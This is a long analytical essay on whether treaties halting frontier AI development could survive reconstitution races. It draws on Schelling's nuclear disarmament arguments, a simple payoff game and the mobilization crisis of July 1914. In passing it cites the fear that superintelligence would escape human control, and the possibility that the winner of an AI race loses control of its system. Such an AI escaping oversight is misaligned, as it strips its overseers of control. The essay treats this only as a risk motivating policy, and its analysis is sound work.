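# Reconstitution races and the stability of deep mutual limits on AI

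## What deep AI limits would stop and what they would leave in place

Deep limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would be agreements between states to stop or reverse the development of the most capable AI systems. They would go further than rules on how companies test, secure and release what they build. Since 2025, research groups have proposed several such agreements in some detail, chiefly because they fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental work, would escape human control. As of December 2026, none is in force.

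A state that stopped training new AI systems under any of these agreements would still have its engineers, its power supply, copies of the systems it had already trained and, in most designs, its chips. Rebuilding a capability that a state gave up or froze under an agreement is called reconstitution. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether states that had given up nuclear weapons would race to rearm at the first serious crisis, and deep limits on AI raise the same worry.

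### Basic terms

A current AI model consists of weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of stored numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets their values by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights. Pre-training is a long first pass over very large general datasets, and post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks and behaviour. The trained weights are a large file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

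Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and often count hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion such steps a second at a precision common in AI work. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have mostly come from very large training runs.

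Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued for five years under a fixed cap on training compute, a run at the cap would reach a capability that had required about 240 times as much compute at the start.

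The remaining terms come from arms control. Latent capability is the knowledge, people, materials and equipment a state could use to build something it does not have in finished form. For example, a country with enrichment plants and nuclear engineers has latent capability for a bomb. The mobilization base is the part of this latent capability that a government can put to work on rebuilding on a known timetable. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break the limits to possession of the forbidden capability.

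Crisis stability means that neither side gains by moving first when conflict looks likely. Two governments acting in good faith may still abandon an agreement they both prefer if each believes that whoever starts rebuilding later will lose. The result is a reconstitution race, in which each side rebuilds because it expects the other to.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. The paper contains a full draft treaty, published in November 2025, which the United States and China would lead and other states would join over time. The treaty's core is a set of caps on training compute. The right-hand column below shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100s at their full rated speed. That is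 the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

Real training reaches only part of the rated speed, so actual training times are longer. The rule on chips therefore helps enforce the rule on training. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025) would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors, and a smaller cluster is too slow to exceed the training cap in secret within a useful time.

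Developers had already trained models with more compute than these caps allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts about thirty models that had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. States could keep using such models but could hardly improve them, because the draft treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and holds it to the lower cap. Runs in the middle band would need written on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list.

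Two further sets of rules would guard against slower erosion of the limits. Chip factories would have to operate under monitoring or close, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Research limits would cover training methods that greatly increase general capability or reduce the compute needed for it, training spread over scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues call the research limits regrettable but argue that without them, algorithmic progress would eventually make widespread consumer computers dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal.

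Under the draft, existing models and chips would keep running, subject to inspection. The researchers would also remain, though Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that, with the chips still in place, breakout time may be too short for others to react, whereas a state that had to rebuild the chip supply chain from nothing might need a decade or more. A rough calculation supports the concern about breakout time. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could, at rated speed, perform the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days. Even if the chips ran several times slower in practice, computing time would delay a determined government by only weeks or a few months.

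Scher and colleagues answer that strong verification and the will to enforce would be enough. But verification mainly catches hidden violations, and they acknowledge that their detection methods do not prevent open ones. The draft relies on enforcement against open violations, from sanctions up to targeted cyber or military action against facilities that are building superintelligence. It also requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and during that year the other parties may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government that expected its rival to break out would have little reason to leave by giving notice, since it would announce its plans a year ahead and lose the capacity to carry them out before it left.

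### Plan A

*AI 2040* (2026), by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario whose main branch is called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the scenario on 9 July. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez's interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the stated chance of Plan A or something like it is 5 to 20%.

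In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that both sides' auditors can enter. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be a hidden remainder, the usual term for weapons, material or chips that a party kept without declaring.

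Plan A forbids a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors and progress speeds up beyond human control. Companies would keep training models, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. They would publish their training methods so that nobody gains much from a secret lead, and regulators would slow software progress so that most improvement came from added compute. In the mid-2030s development would stop at about the level of the best human experts, and researchers would use those systems to work on making AI safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, ten years later than in the group's baseline. Plan A starts as a managed slowdown and becomes a deep limit in the full sense only when development stops in the mid-2030s.

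Hardware would still accumulate. According to the passages quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the participating countries cap growth in their production of robots and compute at a factor of four a year, and the American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. Kokotajlo concedes that if the deal broke down, the race would restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times more compute than before, and would therefore run faster. He proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each side can destroy or switch off the other's AI chips if the deal is broken. In Plan A, this applies to the chips added since the deal.

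The group accepts this risk because it doubts that any such deal can last. Alexander cites the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which held for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and the last one expired in 2026. He also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he reckons lasted barely two years. In a discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team estimated a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040. That is a modeller's judgement with no track record behind it, but it explains why the plan is designed to make good use of the time if an agreement lasts only a decade or so.

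### Plan S

In Plan S, a shorter branch of the same scenario, governments shut frontier AI down with no set end date. All the major nations ban AI research, the subject becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress runs at least ten times slower than before. The reviewer of Plan A quoted above thinks the scenario makes this look too easy, and expects a tenfold slowdown to require massive and intrusive surveillance because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be far harder to draw than it is for cloning.

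Plan S stops the most, but it would still leave knowledge in place, along with whatever a covert project managed to hide. Some versions would also leave the chip industry. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader proposed destroying much of the existing chip stock, the factories and the machines that equip them, and guessed that rebuilding all this and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the authors replied that this would be a variant of Plan S and plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But he thought a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would confer little advantage under Plan A, where compute would be abundant, might confer a large one in a world that had given up its compute.

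According to Mowshowitz, the group does not recommend Plan S because it thinks the plan would be unstable and that governments and publics would be hard to persuade. Nate Soares of MIRI still prefers Plan S because he expects work under Plan A to converge on wrong answers about safety. Much of the disagreement is over how long a halt can last, which nobody has been able to test.

### Where governments stand

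Governments are nowhere near adopting deep limits on AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the position in September 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, and the two countries planned a follow-up ministerial dialogue on AI for September, though one report denied that it would take place. The American agenda was narrow and included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves against AI-directed cyberattacks. On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, rejected a halt: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

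China's state broadcaster had published two principles for the talks, which many observers took for Beijing's conditions. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first show that its rules bind American companies. People inside the industry also pressed for some restraint. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify the means, and the think tank asked only for modest steps such as an emergency line and a regular working group. But Washington has shown that it can hold a model back. It used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks.

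Bessent's reason for refusing a pause, that a rival might carry on, would remain after a treaty was signed. Under deep limits, a government with that worry would have to keep judging whether its rival was about to restart and how far ahead the rival would be by the time anyone noticed. The chips, weights and researchers left on both sides would affect that judgment in two ways. Each government would know it could catch up with a rival that cheated, which lowers the reward for cheating. Each would also know that the other could soon return to the frontier, which is a reason to restart first. What remains could therefore make the agreement either more stable or more fragile.

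## Schelling's argument that disarmed states would race to rearm

Thomas Schelling worked on the nuclear version of this problem for decades. He published "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" in *Foreign Affairs* in 1962, while the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing general disarmament. He developed the argument in "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and returned to it in "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?", a 2009 essay in *Daedalus*.

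By 2009, abolishing nuclear weapons had respectable support again. Henry Kissinger and three other veterans of American government had called for it in the *Wall Street Journal*, and President Barack Obama had endorsed it in a speech in Prague. Schelling complained that none of the advocates explained why a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than one with a few.

Schelling argues that disarmament leaves states able to rebuild their weapons. In a serious crisis, each government must assume that others will do so, and whoever finishes first can coerce its rivals or destroy their efforts. He concludes that governments will prepare in peacetime to rebuild quickly and to strike the places where others would rebuild.

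### What disarmament leaves behind

Schelling wrote in his 1962 article that nothing short of "universal brain surgery" could erase the memory of how to build weapons. A war might start with primitive arms, but both sides could rearm with modern ones as they fought. *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (2016), on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, reproduces the passage. The 1966 chapter gives the United States as an example. By the standards of 1944, the country was close to total disarmament when the Second World War broke out, and almost none of the munitions its forces later used existed in September 1939. The shortage slowed American participation but did not prevent it.

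People and factories, like knowledge, survive disarmament. In a 1976 article, Schelling asked whether India, which had exploded a nuclear device two years earlier, "had the bomb". He concluded that people who asked this hardly cared whether a finished weapon was in storage. They meant that India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make one if it decided to. He compared this with Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

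For Schelling, the useful answer to "does this country have the bomb?" is a schedule of how many weapons, of what explosive power, the government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two. He guessed that India in 2009 might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its staff and supplies. On this definition, disarmament can only push back the dates on a country's schedule. Breakout time is the time until the first weapon on that schedule.

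How quickly a disarmed state could rearm depends largely on fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb, which is slow and expensive to make. Schelling expected governments to hide some. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower could put success in hiding it in doubt. He thought a responsible government would make sure it had such a reserve for a crisis, and would at least have to assume that other governments had one.

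Alex Bollfrass, then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, disputed this in two blog posts, *Freezer Burn, Part I* and *Freezer Burn, Part II* (both 2009). He argued that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. If he is right, far fewer states could rebuild quickly than Schelling's "half a dozen or a dozen" on top of the largest powers, but those two are the states whose rearmament would matter most. Schelling's own description of a disarmed world gives a better reason to doubt the freezer example. A government that wanted usable weapons within weeks would need trained crews, aircraft or missiles, and regular drills, and inspectors would be much more likely to notice those than a lump of metal.

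An article published by Common Dreams argues that the world need not keep nuclear weapons just because they can't be disinvented, since the penny-farthing bicycle can't be disinvented either and people stopped riding it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks abolition is impossible. But Schelling makes the narrower claim that states would still be able to rebuild the weapons, and that a government in a crisis might have a strong reason to do so, whereas no crisis would send anyone back to the penny-farthing.

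### Why a crisis would start the race

Schelling argues that once a major war has begun or looks likely, every responsible government must consider that others will mobilize their capacity to build nuclear weapons. It will therefore start its own effort, in secret or perhaps openly. In this account, the belief that a rival may be building nuclear weapons is reason enough to build them, even for a government that does not want them for their own sake.

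Schelling's main evidence is the Second World War. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet during the war the United States invented, built and used them, and some people in its bomb programme feared that Germany would get there first. In another war, states would already know how to build them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) published a restatement of the point, which held that the incentives to rearm first would be much greater than in the 1940s, when few people understood what the weapons could do or how to build them. Schelling also doubted that a government would accept defeat in a conventional war while it could still build a bomb. In the 1966 chapter, his standard example of military preparations that hurry governments into decisions was the mobilizations of 1914.

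Bollfrass replied that this argument assumes today's governments, only without their warheads. States that had really agreed to disarm would already have decided that the weapons were of little use, and the United States and Russia would have settled their worst disputes, because otherwise neither would have signed. They would also have set up an enforcement system stronger than the present UN Security Council, with a swift conventional military response to any violation. A government would then have less to gain from rebuilding and less reason to fear that its rival was about to.

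The point about who signs such a treaty is a good one, but it applies to the time of signing, and the treaty would have to survive later governments and quarrels. Bollfrass was counting on better relations between Washington and Moscow and a more stable European security system. Russia's war in Ukraine has since damaged both. Schelling wrote in the 1966 chapter that no sober person could be confident that war was gone for good without at least some decades of experience, and that rumours and sharp misunderstandings would continue in the meantime.

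The political scientist Scott Sagan is more optimistic about enforcement in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009), which appeared in the same issue of *Daedalus*. Sagan argues, crediting Charles Glaser, that large arsenals make some leaders complacent about new nuclear states, because they trust deterrence to restrain a country such as North Korea or Iran. In a world without nuclear weapons, nobody could rely on that, and even small-scale cheating would threaten the major powers, so they would take it more seriously. Sagan admits that each would still be tempted to leave enforcement to others.

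Sagan's argument is persuasive for small states, and all his cases of past violations (North Korea, Iran and Syria) concern small or middling powers. In *The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm*, Schelling had already considered the harder case of a major country that rearmed on its own, which he called the knottiest problem for an international force. He imagined an American party that campaigned on rearmament, won the election, waited for inauguration, denounced the agreement and started to build. He asked at what point the force should intervene. If the government built only a modest force suited to retaliation, he could hardly imagine a civilized international authority bombing the country to stop it. A crash programme during a war would be easier to condemn, but attacking a great power would also be riskiest then. Sagan's enforcement would probably catch a small cheat, but it would do much less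 about two great powers that each say they are rearming because of the other.

### What the first to finish could do

Racing to rearm makes sense only if the winner gains something that the loser cannot soon take back. Schelling describes several ways a government might use its first few weapons, all of them, he says drily, in the interest of self-defence. It could attack its enemy's mobilization base, keep building weapons, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped its programme and let in teams to search for laboratories, material and skilled people. It could also try to kill the enemy's leaders while demanding surrender.

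In the 1966 chapter, Schelling argued that a small lead could be enough. A side that expected to have a few dozen megatons of explosive power before its opponent would expect to dominate, whether rearming took days or months. The advantage would be greatest if the opponent's nuclear plants were easy to bomb, because the winner of the race would use its first weapons to destroy them. Commandos, saboteurs or conventional explosives might do this without nuclear weapons. Schelling compared the plants to the king in chess, which each side must protect above all else. Such a war might kill fewer people than a nuclear exchange in the 1960s, because a victor facing no retaliation could take its time and negotiate. If one side's lead were obvious, an ultimatum might settle the matter without fighting.

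Bollfrass thinks Schelling overrates what a handful of nuclear bombs could do. He relies on the writer Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities, the one thing nuclear weapons do well, has never won a war. In the American Civil War, General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and facing certain defeat. A few nuclear weapons would be of little use against armies.

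This counts against the idea that the first state with a bomb could simply order everyone else to surrender. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that the state could attack its rival's nuclear plants, which are few, fixed in place and far easier to destroy than an army. The race also depends on what leaders believe about the weapons. If both governments were confident that a few bombs are not decisive, neither would hurry, but one frightened government that thought otherwise could start the race by itself. Bollfrass expects that a disarmed world would already have accepted Wilson's view, which again assumes that this opinion would last through a crisis.

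### Plans, targets and the nervous world

If this is right, governments would prepare to rearm before any crisis began. Schelling expects that the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen other countries would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild nuclear weapons and to commandeer aircraft or missiles to carry them. They would list their rivals' nuclear facilities as targets and hold practice drills. Their intelligence agencies would give top priority to finding the other side's mobilization bases. He called the result "a nervous world" in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

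Schelling had been less pessimistic in 1966. *The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm* concludes that a disarmed world could be either more or less stable than an armed one, depending on whether it was safe to be second to rearm. A government that could start late and still protect itself could wait and see. Schelling therefore wanted negotiators to design what he called "stable equal readiness for rearmament". They would scatter and duplicate the standby facilities so that no small attack could destroy them all, and make weapons suited to retaliation easier to rebuild than weapons suited to a first strike. They might also try to make rebuilding take longer, though he was not sure that this would deter anyone, since a longer race can still be worth winning. More time would at least make a small head start less valuable and allow states to renegotiate before the race was well under way.

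The 2009 essay also suggests, in a single sentence, that a crash "rearmament agreement" "just might" work in a crisis. Each side would build a small arsenal, just enough to deter attack, under the same inspections that had policed disarmament. Inspectors could then show each government that its rival was building no more than the agreed number, which would remove much of the reason to hurry and the main reason to strike. But governments on the edge of war would have to agree on numbers and dates, and a country that could rebuild faster would have to hold back.

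Critics also question what Schelling compares his nervous world with. Michael Quinlan, a British writer on nuclear strategy, had objected that peace based on the mere ability to rebuild would require "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan answered that a world with many nuclear states would require it too, "and in spades", because a failure of wisdom there would have worse consequences. He does not think the present order of eight or nine nuclear states can last, so he sees a choice between moving towards abolition and living with many more nuclear states. He also expects the fear that others will follow to restrain a government tempted to rebuild. Sverre Lodgaard makes a related complaint in *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2009), in the same issue of *Daedalus*. He argues that if assessments of each step towards a world without nuclear weapons leave out the advantages of that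 world, people will judge the step by its effects within the existing international system and give little weight to what the whole effort could gain.

Schelling based his case for the existing system on its record. No state had used nuclear weapons in war for more than 63 years, although nuclear-armed states had fought some eight wars. He credited both mutual deterrence and a taboo on using the weapons, and he did not want to trade this "nuclear quiet" for a race to rebuild. The record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would have about a 53% chance of getting through 63 years without one. So we cannot tell from the record whether standing arsenals are very safe or the world has been moderately lucky. Neither Schelling nor his critics put a number on the risk in a disarmed world, so comparing it with the risk of keeping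 arsenals, which they all agree is necessary, remains mostly a matter of judgment.

### An illustrative game

A simple game shows how two governments that both prefer the treaty could still end up in a race. Each must choose whether to wait or rebuild without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are made up for illustration, and higher is better. They show the results for one government, and the other faces the same table.

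| | Rival waits | Rival rebuilds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government waits | 10 | 0 |
| Government rebuilds | 8 | 4 |

If both governments wait, they keep the treaty, which is the best outcome for both. A government that rebuilds alone gains an advantage over its rival, but it pays for the weapons and loses the treaty, so it gets 8. If it waits while the rival rebuilds, it is at the rival's mercy and gets 0. If both rebuild, they enter an expensive and dangerous race on equal terms, and each gets 4.

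Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the rival will rebuild. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − p) on average and rebuilding is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, so waiting is better when p is below 1/3. Above that, even a government that prefers the treaty will break it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the standard account of such situations, in which states arm out of fear though each would rather that nobody did.

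Two smaller suspicions can together exceed the one-in-three threshold. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival has already decided to rebuild for reasons of its own, and a 20% chance that, if not, the rival will rebuild out of fear. The total chance that the rival rebuilds is then 36%. The rival's analysts can make the same calculation about the government.

The threshold also moves with the value of winning. If the payoff for rebuilding alone goes up from 8 to 9.5, because the first few weapons would give more complete control over the rival, the threshold falls to 1/9. Both governments still like mutual waiting best, yet a suspicion of about 11% is now enough to make either of them rebuild. In general the threshold is

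(cost of rebuilding needlessly) ÷ (cost of rebuilding needlessly + cost of being caught waiting).

In the original table, a state loses 2 by rebuilding needlessly (10 − 8) and 4 by being caught waiting (4 − 0), which gives 2/(2 + 4), or 2/6. With the higher payoff, the fraction is 0.5/4.5.

The objections can be expressed as changes to the payoffs. If enforcement cut the lone rebuilder's payoff from 8 to 6, the threshold would rise to 1/2. If a few bombs were as indecisive as Bollfrass believes, or if standby plants were well scattered, being caught waiting might be worth 3 instead of 0, and the threshold would be 2/3. Both changes together would raise it to 4/5, so a government would need to be very suspicious of the other before breaking the treaty. Schelling's 1966 advice, to reduce the gain from being ahead and the penalty for being slow, amounts to lowering the first payoff and raising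 the second.

The game leaves out time. Real governments can watch each other and respond, so good monitoring would make waiting safer than it is in the table, as long as a government that saw its rival start rearming had time to catch up.

### The four steps as claims about AI

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), the historian Francis Gavin returns to Schelling to look for Cold War lessons about emerging technologies. When applied to deep limits on AI, each of the four steps becomes a claim that could be true or false.

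The first claim is that a state that accepted the limits would keep a schedule for returning to the frontier. The schedule would show how capable a system the state could train, and how many copies it could run, by what date, rather than numbers of warheads. The dates would be early under the MIRI draft and much later under an agreement that also destroyed chips and chip factories.

The next claim is that in a serious confrontation, such as one over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing would each have to assume that the other was about to resume training. This holds only if leaders think that more capable AI would arrive soon enough to affect the outcome, and doubt that they could detect a restart and still catch up.

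The claim about winning is that the first state to pass the limits could use its new systems to coerce its rival, or to disable the rival's data centres, before the rival caught up. This is less certain than in the nuclear case, because the first atomic bomb had a known and enormous effect, whereas nobody can say in advance how much power a somewhat better model would give its owner. The winner of an AI race might also lose control of what it built, a possibility Schelling did not have to consider. If a government in the game expects to do no better by racing than by waiting while its rival races ahead, because nobody would control the result either way, the threshold rises to 1 and the government has no reason to join the race at any level of suspicion. Governments that did not share this fear would still face the original table.

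The last claim is that both sides would keep restart plans, a reserve of engineers and a list of the other's data centres, chip factories and power supplies to attack. The MIRI draft would make part of this official by providing for military enforcement, and its inspectors would know where the large clusters are. Schelling noticed the same problem in proposals to store warheads under inspection, which would reveal their locations to a potential attacker. In an AI counterpart to his agreed rearmament, two governments that could no longer maintain a halt might resume training together, under inspection and at a matched pace, as they do in Plan A.

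## Mobilization and the outbreak of war in 1914

The summer of 1914 is the best-documented case of governments preparing for war because they feared being late. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Within six weeks a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia had become a war that also involved Germany, Russia, France and Britain. Historians still disagree about how much the military preparations contributed. If the preparations themselves pulled governments into war, then plans to rebuild AI in a crisis would be dangerous even between governments that wanted to keep a treaty. If leaders instead knew the risk and accepted it, governments' aims matter more than their plans for rebuilding.

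### How mobilization worked

The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform in peacetime. The rest were reservists, men who had done their military service and gone back to civilian work. When a government ordered mobilization, these men reported to depots, collected weapons and joined their regiments. They then boarded trains that staff officers had scheduled long in advance. In about two weeks an army could multiply its size and reach the frontier with its horses, food and ammunition.

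The mobilization timetable left little room to reconsider. Schelling compared it to rush hour at Grand Central station in New York, where any pause would throw everything into confusion. The blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (Isegoria, 2026) reproduces the passage and much of Schelling's chapter.

Germany depended on speed more than any other power. It expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia had more men but took longer to assemble them. General Alfred von Schlieffen's plan sent most of the German army west through neutral Belgium to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia. Every day that Russia gained at the start made the plan harder to carry out.

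The plan also required the early capture of Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction. German officers thought they could take its bridges and tunnels intact only by surprise. Standing army units were therefore to attack as soon as the mobilization order went out, long before most reservists reached the front. Other countries could at least in principle mobilize and wait, but Germany had no plan for doing so. The general staff kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it.

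### From 28 July to 1 August

By late July several governments had taken large risks. Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary even if war with Serbia brought in Russia. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *July Crisis 1914*, ministers in Vienna then wrote an ultimatum to Serbia that they meant to be unacceptable. Russia responded on 25 July with secret preliminary measures that would speed up any later mobilization.

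On 28 July, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia announced that it would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, had just read Serbia's conciliatory reply to the ultimatum and thought it removed the reason for war. He wanted Austria to occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and stop there. Bethmann waited half a day and then passed a much weaker version of this proposal to Vienna. Meanwhile Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's position was getting worse daily while its likely opponents prepared.

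On 29 July, Russian generals told their ministers that no plan for a partial mobilization existed, and that improvising one would wreck the timetable for a general one. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization, but that evening, after a telegram from the Kaiser, he cancelled it just as officers were about to send the order, and let the partial mobilization go ahead. Germany had warned Russia that day that it would respond even to partial mobilization. Late in the evening Berlin received a warning from London that Britain would probably join a continental war, and at about three the next morning Bethmann pressed Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement.

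On 30 July, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and the generals persuaded the Tsar to return to general mobilization, and the order went out that evening. They expected war with Germany and feared it was already mobilizing in secret. In Berlin, Moltke had urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize and promised that Germany would follow. Late that night, before they knew of the Russian order, German leaders agreed to decide by noon the next day whether to mobilize.

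On 31 July, confirmation of the Russian mobilization order reached Berlin at 11:45 a.m., and Germany began preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. It then gave Russia twelve hours to stop all military measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary, and demanded that France say whether it would stay neutral.

Russia did not stop mobilizing, and on 1 August Germany declared war on it and ordered full mobilization. France mobilized the same afternoon, and German troops entered Luxembourg. A mistaken report then led the Kaiser to hope that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

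### The argument that preparation drove the war

In Schelling's account, reliance on railways and reserves trapped governments that might have preferred to wait. A country prepared to defend itself by taking the same steps it would take to attack, so its neighbours could not tell which it intended. If Russia mobilized fully as a precaution, it threatened Germany. If it mobilized only against Austria-Hungary, it left itself open to a German attack, because it could not easily switch to full mobilization.

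He blamed technology and geography for much of this. If a hundred miles of rough sea had separated each power from the enemy it feared most, the weapons of 1914 would have favoured the invaded country. Even a government that wanted war would then have tried to goad its opponent into attacking first.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that the advantage of attacking existed mostly in people's minds. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, as several recent wars had shown, yet European armies believed that a quick attack would be decisive. He breaks the incentive to move first into three parts:

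- how secretly a state can prepare
- how far a secret start would shift the balance of forces
- how much territory the new balance would let the state take or hold

Many leaders in 1914 thought all three were large. General Joseph Joffre told the French cabinet that once Germany had begun preparing, each day France delayed calling up reservists would cost it ten to twelve miles of territory. Russian and French officials feared that Germany could mobilize without anyone noticing.

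The actual gains were smaller. Van Evera estimates that governments detected signs of most major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. A state could therefore gain at most about two to four days by moving before a rival. He concludes that the war was only "in some modest measure preemptive", where "preemptive" means that someone acted to avoid being second.

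He gives at least as much weight to preventive motives, the wish to fight now because the rival will be stronger later. Such motives persist after a crisis ends. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years and was building railways towards the German frontier. Moltke told the German foreign secretary in May that Germany could still match its enemies, but that he did not know how it could in two or three years.

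### The argument that leaders chose it

The historian Marc Trachtenberg's "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990) rejects the idea that railway timetables forced Europe into war. It argues that political leaders, including the Russians, understood that general mobilization would lead almost at once to war, and that Russia ordered it because its leaders had come to believe war was unavoidable. In the forum *New Light on 1914* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, he pointed out that Russia hid its preliminary measures, which it would have had no need to do if it had thought them free of risk.

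MIT's course handout *The Origins of World War I* takes the opposite view of the civilians, holding that Sazonov and the Tsar apparently did not realize until late in the crisis that mobilization meant war, and that their generals probably talked them into the early steps. But it also records that Sazonov exclaimed "C'est la guerre Européenne!" when he heard of the Austrian ultimatum on 24 July. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Sazonov understood the danger but misjudged the timing. Van Evera cites evidence that he thought Russia could begin general mobilization without Germany knowing at once, but the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing it to the Russian foreign ministry on the morning it began.

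Trachtenberg argues that military preparation also started the diplomacy. He thinks Bethmann turned to a settlement when he learned of Russia's partial mobilization, so without the risk of war this created, there might have been no late peace effort for the generals to interrupt. This depends on what changed Bethmann's mind, and the MIT handout lists the British warning and Belgian preparations as other possible causes. Trachtenberg still calls the opposing argument, that Russian general mobilization cut off a likely settlement, powerful and largely correct, with the qualification that fear of war had made the settlement likely.

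Two scholars who replied to him in the Jervis and colleagues forum think the sequence of orders matters much less. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected to lose ground to Russia, and the historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees. The political scientist Jack Levy puts more weight on the situation all the governments were in. Summarizing his 1990–91 study, he judged that power, alliances, leaders' interests and domestic troubles had already made war likely by the day of the assassination. Leaders had a little room to manoeuvre without seriously harming those interests, and it shrank each day. On this account, they could have stopped but were unwilling to accept the harm.

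The evidence favours Trachtenberg and Levy on motives. Vienna and Berlin accepted the risk of a European war weeks before mobilization began, and before Germany learned of the Russian order, it had already decided to settle the question of its own mobilization by noon on 31 July. But military preparations shortened the end of the crisis. Between 29 and 31 July, Bethmann and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, both moved towards a compromise. A slower military system would have given them perhaps another week, though nobody can know whether they would have used it well.

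### Whether a rebuild of AI would be as dangerous

The July crisis suggests that preparation is dangerous when the side that starts first gains a lead, or believes it does, when the steps look the same whether they are for defence or attack, and when stopping would leave a government worse off than if it had never started. When all three conditions hold, a quarrel that leaders might otherwise settle is more likely to become a war, though the conditions don't cause the quarrel. A rebuild of frontier AI would meet some of these conditions more fully than others.

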